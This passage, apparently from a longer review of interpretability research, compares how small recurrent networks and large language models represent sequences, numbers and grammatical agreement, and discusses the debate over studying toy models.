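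The GRUs used learned embeddings as wide as the hidden layer, so the narrowest embeddings had 48 coordinates for 30 symbols and a marker. By the rank condition, one-hot inputs would have allowed the same functions, so magnitude storage is also possible with them. But the two designs train differently, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether GRUs with one-hot inputs would still learn magnitude storage.

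### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

In the repeat task, the form of storage changed with the network's size. He and colleagues kept the size, task and training procedure fixed and changed only the random seed. They trained 30 GRUs on running parity, with one-hot inputs and six hidden units, and all of them classified all 64 strings correctly. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carries the parity. Let $\mu_S$ be the success rate when an interchange intervention copies the set of units S. The circuit size at a threshold τ is

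$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

At a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Copying no units succeeds about half of the time, so a set of units that passes this threshold must succeed in at least 80% of the cases where the base and donor have different parities.

These counts make the differences look sharper than they are. A network whose best pair succeeds in 89.9% of cases needs three units, and one whose best pair succeeds in 90.1% needs two, although the networks may be almost identical. He and colleagues saw one network cross the 90% threshold during training. Its circuit size fell from four to three between steps 100 and 200, while its accuracy on the task was 100% before and after. The success rate of the best set of each size is more informative than the circuit size alone.

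They found similar variation in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model with 124 million parameters. Each test sentence names two people and stops just before saying who receives something from one of them, and the model has to complete it with the other person's name. The researchers exchanged the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, rather than hidden units. At the 90% threshold, OpenAI's original model needed three of its 144 heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained by another group with different seeds, each needed two.

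OpenAI's model and the other five differ in more than their seeds, so the fairest comparison is among the five. These still differed at a threshold of 95%, with three needing two heads and two needing three. Their best pairs succeeded in between 90.5% and 97.5% of cases, so this difference also depends partly on the threshold. In all five models, the best pair consisted of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from 0. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, like the order of hidden units, so these circuits may be more alike than their head numbers suggest.

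Even so, a known task and clean inputs don't determine what form a representation takes or where it is located. To claim that GRUs in general solve a task in a certain way, researchers need to repeat the analysis on networks with different seeds and sizes. Csordás and colleagues' control shows that details such as what the network receives while it answers can matter too.

Training from different random seeds may still miss some solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the same tasks with different dynamics and encoded the task variables less linearly. Some also did better on difficult inputs unlike those in training. Ordinary training seems to favour certain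 solutions, so even when networks from different seeds agree, the task may not require the solution they share.

### How many interventions a claim needs

For six hidden units, a researcher can test every set on every combination of inputs. In larger models there are too many inputs, so the success rate has to come from a sample. He and colleagues proved a lower bound on the size of that sample. Suppose the claim is that some set of at most k units has a success rate above τ, and the best such set has a true rate of μ. A test that wrongly accepts the claim with probability at most α, and always accepts it eventually when it is true, needs on average at least

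$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu, \tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau) = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

interventions. The quantity kl(μ, τ) measures how much evidence one intervention provides, on average, that the true rate is μ rather than τ. When the two are close, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau) \approx \frac{(\mu-\tau)^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}$$

so halving the gap makes the test about four times as expensive. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, a best set that succeeds in 94% of cases requires at least 293 interventions, and one that succeeds in 91% requires at least 5,230. The test that He and colleagues designed needed a median of 1,280 and 22,500 on a parity network. Checking all 42 sets of at most three units on all 512 combinations takes only 21,504 runs and gives exact answers, which is a practical advantage of such small networks.

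The opposite claim, that no smaller set is enough, usually takes much more work to establish. One successful set proves that a small circuit exists, but ruling out small circuits requires evidence against every candidate.

Ignoring sampling error can easily produce false claims. In the GPT-2 models, the researchers tried a common shortcut: testing every candidate set on the same prompts and accepting the claim if any set passed the threshold. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so the claim was false. Using the shortcut, they still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because choosing the best of many sets favours those that scored well by chance.

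### When two networks share an explanation

If equally accurate networks can have different circuits, researchers need a criterion for when two networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether networks share an explanation depends on its level of detail. All networks that give the same answers share an explanation that covers only inputs and outputs, while only identical networks share one that specifies every weight. For six-symbol strings, the 30 GRUs share the explanation that they implement the two-state parity automaton, but they don't all share one that specifies how many units carry the parity.

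Sun and Toneva also developed a test that doesn't require writing the explanation down. For a network A, it creates variants by changing components that don't affect A's behaviour on the task, so that each variant should have the same explanation. It then checks whether A's activations are closer to those of a variant or to those of another network, B, and does the same with the roles of A and B reversed. Two sets of activations count as close if linear maps can convert each into the other with little error. If f is the fraction of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

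$$1 - |2f - 1|$$

A score of 1 means the other network is as likely as the variant to be closer, and a score of 0 means the test always distinguishes the two.

They checked this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-wrote six transformers that solve the task, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and produced 100 variants of each. Pairs with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while sorting and counting solutions averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely two solutions were related. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the score separated GPT-2 models from Pythia, another family of language models, which agrees with earlier analyses of their circuits.

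Sun and Toneva tested only transformers, and the method requires a researcher to know which components are irrelevant before creating the variants. Their restriction to linear maps also matters because, as they note, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm if any map between a network and an explanation is allowed. Non-linear interventions such as the one for magnitude storage have the same risk, so it matters that Csordás and colleagues used a formula with few parameters and tested it on new sequences.

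Linear maps would distinguish the two kinds of storage in the repeat task. If a network has a separate subspace for each position, a linear map can extract the symbols, shrink each according to its position and add them up, which gives the state of the toy magnitude scheme. In general, no linear map can reverse this, because recovering the second symbol requires finding the first and subtracting it. Comparing the networks in only one direction could therefore make the two kinds of storage look the same.

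## Comparing small tasks with models of real language

Findings about small networks apply to language models only if both kinds of network solve related problems in similar ways. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) discusses this idea as the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits occur across tasks and models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that if it is true, researchers may be able to transfer knowledge from toy models to state-of-the-art ones. A few studies examine whether the hypothesis is true by applying the same method to networks trained on synthetic tasks and to networks trained on real text.

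### Storing digits and storing sentences

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether recurrent networks store a sequence as a sum of symbol-position pairs. In this scheme, every symbol has a vector f, called a filler, and every position has a vector r, called a role. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ multiplies each entry of f by each entry of r, which gives a table of numbers. The representation of the sequence is the sum of these tables:

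$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

With one-hot vectors, the sum for the sequence 5, 2, 4 is a table with one row per digit and one column per position. The first column has a 1 in the row for 5, the second in the row for 2 and the third in the row for 4. All other entries are 0.

McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs with 60 hidden units to read up to six digits and reproduce them. An encoder network reads the digits, and a decoder network writes the output from the encoder's final hidden state. The researchers fitted a formula to these hidden states, using vectors for the digits (fillers), vectors for their positions (roles) and a linear map. They then replaced the encoder with the fitted formula and checked whether the unchanged decoder still produced the right digits. They did the same for networks trained on three other tasks, including interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the left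 and right ends. The table shows the decoder's accuracy for different ways of counting positions, averaged over five networks per task.

| Training task | From the left | From the right | From both ends | Positions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleave them | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

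A formula without recurrence could therefore replace the encoder almost perfectly in the repeat task. But the good fit doesn't show how the network keeps positions apart, because it is compatible with both a separate subspace for each position and the toy magnitude code, in which each symbol has a smaller magnitude than the one before. A role can be a single number, and the sum with roles 1, 0.4 and 0.16 is exactly the magnitude code for the repeat task.

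The same method revealed much less structure in four published networks that turn English sentences into vectors. The researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and measured how often they gave the same answer on vectors from the fitted formula. On three tasks about sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, including word positions in the formula made no marked difference. For a network trained on film reviews, average agreement was 81% without positions and 82% to 83% with them. Positions mattered more when the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a network that combines words along a parse tree, agreement on this task was 76% with tree positions and 58% without positions.

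All four networks also showed some sensitivity to structure on carefully constructed sentences. For example, if a network counts positions from the left, the difference between its representations of "I see now" and "I see" should equal the difference between those of "you know now" and "you know". If it counts from the right, the two differences should not be equal. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks have a weak notion of structure, but that information about the words themselves largely masks it.

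The decoder is a stricter test than a sentiment classifier because it has to recover every digit in order. The classifier may need only a few words, so it could miss word order that the sentence vectors contain. The results for sorting also suggest that the training task matters more than the difference between digits and English. Sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, and the networks trained on it discarded most of that order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the tasks used to train sentence encoders may not depend much on sentence structure either.

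### From a toy translation task to French

*Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Cao and colleagues, 2021) moves from synthetic to real data in steps. Its main networks use attention. At each output step, the decoder takes the dot product of its hidden state with every encoder hidden state, then receives an average of the encoder states that gives more weight to those with larger dot products.

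To analyse this, the researchers write each hidden state as a sum:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at step t over many sequences. The vector $\chi_x$ is the average of what remains after subtracting $\mu_t$, taken over all occurrences of the word x, and $\Delta h_t$ is the rest. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B at step 1, and 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B at step 2. The position averages are 1 and 2, the word averages are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, and $\Delta h_t$ is zero. If the value for A also depended on the preceding letter, $\Delta h_t$ would include that dependence.

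The simplest task replaces each letter with its number in the alphabet, so B, A, C becomes 2, 1, 3. The remainder was negligible in this task. The position averages directed the decoder to the right input step, and the word averages worked as a dictionary because each pointed in the same direction as the readout weights for the correct output.

In a harder synthetic task, networks translate commands. "Run left" becomes LTURN RUN, "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, and "and" has no output. Finally, the researchers trained networks on English and French sentences of up to 15 words. The last row gives percentages for the network with recurrence and for a version without it.

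| | Letters | Commands | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input code | one-hot | one-hot | learned embedding |
| Input words | 3 | 6 and a separator | 30,000 |
| Attention scores due to position averages | nearly all | more than 77% | no dominant term |
| Variance of a word's hidden states removed with the position average | most | 90% and 95% | 8% and 25% |

The dictionary also appeared in real English-to-French translation. For instance, the readout weights for "la", "le" and "les" all had their largest dot product with the word average for "the". The position averages of the encoder and decoder still followed similar curves, but they explained much less of the attention, and what they did explain was mainly at the start of a sentence. Later in a sentence, the positions of English words and their French translations differ more, by amounts that vary between sentences.

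The last step changed the vocabulary, the input encoding and the data at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the position averages already explained less in the command task than in the letter task, and the command task used one-hot inputs. Changes in word order and length can therefore weaken the simple explanation, even without an embedding layer.

The decomposition gave little insight even into the letter task when the recurrent network had no attention. Such a network's hidden state has to carry all the earlier letters, so averages for the current position and letter leave out much of what it contains.

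### Periodic codes for numbers

Networks trained on modular addition often represent numbers as waves, like the LSTM for addition modulo 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers fitted the activations for a number a with the formula

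$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

where C is a fitted matrix. As in the Fourier code for modular addition, the cosine-sine pairs form circles on which a network can add numbers by adding their angles. The term a stretches the circles into a helix. On the circle for T = 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2, and 2 is the last digit of 12. This method is known as the Clock algorithm, and researchers first proposed it for one-layer transformers trained on modular addition.

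To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a wrong first number and replaced its activations with the values the helix formula gives for the right number. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The nine directions along which the activations vary most, which give a fit of the same size, raised it by only 6.13. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than these directions (5.16 against 6.65), so it probably doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number.

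The researchers also traced how GPT-J does the addition. Attention heads copy the codes for both numbers to the last position in the text, layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the angles.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a rival explanation of the same three models, which is that many neurons each apply a simple heuristic. One neuron, for example, most strongly promotes the outputs "5", "005" and "05". The paper assigns this neuron two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for a pattern of digits.

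The two explanations are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 has a period of 10, so its input could come from the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. These descriptions gave about 75% of the performance of the neurons' real inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses, and the code for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B. The evidence that these models use periodic codes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add with a single algorithm.

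*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B solves weekday problems by first doing ordinary addition, although these problems require addition modulo 7 and so seem a better match for the toy task. To find the day five days after Saturday, with Monday as day 1, the model computes 6 + 5 = 11 and then converts 11 to day 4, Thursday. It uses periodic codes for the sum, as small networks do, but not their one-step method of adding modulo 7.

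### When a periodic pattern is usable

A model's embeddings can also show a periodic pattern without encoding numbers in a useful way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 vary with each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings. They found the same peaks without a model, by counting how often each number occurs in the training text.

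They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. For the remainder modulo 10, which is the number's last digit, the probe on a transformer with about 300 million parameters was about 87% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. An LSTM of similar size, trained on the same text, had a stronger peak at period 10, but its probe did no better than guessing.

A one-dimensional example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Write a number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and give it the embedding

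$$e(n) = r + Bm$$

If B = 0.001, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at 3, 3.001 and 3.002, so all numbers ending in 3 form a tight cluster. If B = 1, then 4 and 13 are both at 4, and no probe can distinguish their last digits. The average embeddings for the ten last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the period-10 peaks are equally strong.

Recurrence doesn't seem to have limited the LSTM. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, learned usable codes. The LSTM also improved when the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

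Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When every number was a single symbol, the learned code varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and probes for remainders performed near chance. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into blocks of three, the networks learned nearly perfect codes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Splitting the numbers creates modular additions. For example, the last block of 234,567 + 111,800 is 567 + 800 modulo 1,000, or 367. How a model divides its input into symbols can therefore affect whether findings about modular addition apply to ordinary addition.

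### What a controlled vocabulary leaves out

In many toy tasks, all symbols are equally frequent and no two are more alike than any others. In real language, "cat" resembles "dog" more than "plate", and a few words make up a large part of any text. Controlled vocabularies can include some of this structure, as Elman's nouns and verbs did, but only if the researcher builds it in.

Fu and colleagues separated the effects of frequency and context by removing information from real text. They trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text and probed its embeddings for the last digit of each number. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

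| Training text | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, so unequal frequencies are enough to produce a pattern that looks like knowledge of numbers. The transformer needed information about which words and other numbers occur near each number to learn a usable code. A toy task with equally frequent symbols avoids the misleading pattern, but it also hides a source of error that matters in a language model.

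Toy tasks also have less ambiguity than real language, since each symbol usually has one fixed role. In the command task of Aitken and colleagues, "twice" is an exception because its output depends on the verb before it. Even with one-hot inputs, the architecture determined where the network resolved this ambiguity. The network with recurrence did so in its hidden state, which was nearly the same after "run twice" as after "run run". The network without recurrence reduced its attention to "twice" and read the preceding verb again.

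Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, added a different kind of ambiguity to modular arithmetic. Their transformers predict sequences in which one of several rules determines each number from the previous two, modulo 127. A sequence that starts 1, 2, 3 could continue with 5 if each number is the sum of the previous two, or with 4 if each number is twice the previous one minus the one before that.

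A two-layer transformer learned ten rules when a label named the rule at each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the numbers. More or wider layers raised this to three, but no model trained on four rules together learned them all. The original model did learn four when the rules were added one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because only the labelled rules could change within a sequence. Still, a model's success with labelled rules is weak evidence that it can infer them, and text rarely comes with such labels.

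### More features than dimensions

A network with a large vocabulary may also have more words to represent than dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. The smallest network in the repeat task of Csordás and colleagues has 48 hidden units, enough for 30 symbols to each have their own perpendicular direction, but 650 units are too few for the 50,000 words of a typical language model. With random directions, two word vectors of length 1 in 650 dimensions would typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{650}$, or 0.04, in magnitude.

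Overlap does little harm if few features are active at once. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 set 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of its state with that feature's vector, and a ReLU sets negative results to 0. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

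One-hot symbols don't overlap at the input, but superposition can build up over time in a recurrent network because the hidden state has to keep earlier symbols while new ones arrive. In the repeat task, each of the 270 combinations of symbol and position is a feature. If the features had random directions in 48 units, the other eight stored symbols would add a typical error of $\sqrt{8/48}$, or 0.41, to the reading of a feature whose true value is 1. With 1,024 units the error would be 0.09, and there would be room to make all 270 directions perpendicular. A task with a small vocabulary can therefore create the same kind of pressure toward superposition as a large vocabulary.

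The digit networks of McCoy and colleagues have 60 hidden units. Counting positions from the left gives 60 features, one for each of ten digits in six positions, but a formula using these features reached only 87% on the repeat task. Counting from both ends distinguishes 21 positions across sequences of one to six digits, and the formula with the resulting 210 features reached 99%. Some of the 210 directions must overlap in the 60-dimensional state, but the harm is limited because features from sequences of different lengths never occur together. When the researchers split the 60 units between two encoders that read in opposite directions, and split the decoder in the same way, the networks' own accuracy fell from 99.9% to 83.4%. They suggest that 30 units for each direction may be too few.

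Researchers can also create the shortage on purpose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes, describes a toy model that has to fit the work of five attention heads into two. The arrangement of the five heads strongly resembled the overlapping directions in Anthropic's earlier toy models of superposition. This result depended on sparsity, as the researchers tended not to see superposition when the weights that determine what each head passes on were dense.

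Suppressing superposition can lead a model to encode information in how strongly a neuron activates. Anthropic trained a one-layer language model to keep few neurons active and forced all information to pass through them. One neuron then responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used the difference to predict the next piece of text. A softmax can separate such levels. For example, if a neuron's activation is x and three outputs have scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, the first score is highest at x = 1, the second at x = 2 and the third at x = 3. Small GRUs also use magnitude to distinguish what they store. Anthropic's result shows that this kind of code can occur in a model of real text, although it took an artificial constraint to produce it there.

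### Number units in an LSTM language model

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a language model without starting from a toy task. They wanted to know how it makes a verb agree with a distant subject, as in "the boy near the cars greets". The model is an LSTM that another group had trained on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an embedding of width 650 and two layers of 650 hidden units.

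"The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" tests a network on sentences built from small pools of words, so the test vocabulary is controlled even though the training text's is not. The paper sets each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measures how often the network still prefers the correct verb form. Accuracy fell most when unit 776 or unit 988 was set to zero.

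| Test sentences | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the network depended on unit 988 for distant singular subjects and on unit 776 for distant plural ones. Removing unit 988 had little effect on the natural sentences, so testing with them would not have revealed its role. A controlled vocabulary can be useful for testing a network that learned from ordinary text.

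In each of the two units, the input gate opens when a subject of the right number arrives, and the unit stores that number. The input gate then closes, with a slight delay, and the forget gate stays close to 1, so later nouns don't overwrite the stored value.

Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that could control these gates. Unit 1150 is active from the subject to its verb, even when another clause comes between them. It has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and unusually strong negative connections to their input gates, so while it is active, it pushes both units to keep what they have stored. The gate activity and the weights thus support the same explanation as the tests that set units to zero. They also replicated their key findings in networks with other random seeds.

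Ten other units in the second layer also represent number, but only that of the most recent noun, which is enough for short sentences but misleading in "the boy near the cars". Lakretz and colleagues suggest that these units may cause some of the network's errors. Still, the long-distance mechanism uses surprisingly few units for a network that has to represent 50,000 words in 650 dimensions, so pressure towards superposition doesn't force a network to spread every feature over many units.

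### The dispute over toy models

ARC argues that researchers need to understand small networks first. If they cannot explain the accuracy of a network with 432 weights, they have little reason to trust a supposedly complete explanation of one with billions. A failed explanation is also easier to recognise in a small network, because researchers can compare it with everything the network does.

The objection to toy networks is that explanations of them may not apply to larger models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition as an intermediate step, which someone who knew only networks trained on modular addition would not have predicted. Lakretz and colleagues also explained an important behaviour of a language model without first understanding a smaller one, and researchers have found circuits in GPT-2 the same way.

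Anthropic's researchers began with networks of one to three layers, each with 16 to 64 neurons, that classify handwritten digits. They thought these would be easier to explain than language models, but found the problem "harder than we expected" and eventually switched to language models. ARC's supporters can point out that the small networks remain unexplained. Sceptics can cite one explanation Anthropic considers for the difficulty, that small models may be "pathological in some way" and lack clear abstractions. Anthropic's other suggested explanation is superposition, which would affect large models too.

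Nobody can write down the exact rule for recognising a handwritten 7, so the researchers had no correct computation to compare these image networks with, as they would have had for a synthetic task. Their difficulty is evidence that a small network isn't automatically easy to explain, but it is weaker evidence about small networks trained on a known rule.

Switching to language models didn't solve the problem of completeness either. Anthropic found interpretable features in the image networks, and later in an eight-layer transformer and in models with billions of parameters. It still had no clear evidence that the models used these features, or that it had found all of them.

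ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of a network's overall accuracy, while Lakretz and colleagues wanted to know how a network handles one grammatical rule. They could answer that question without explaining most of the network's 1,300 units.
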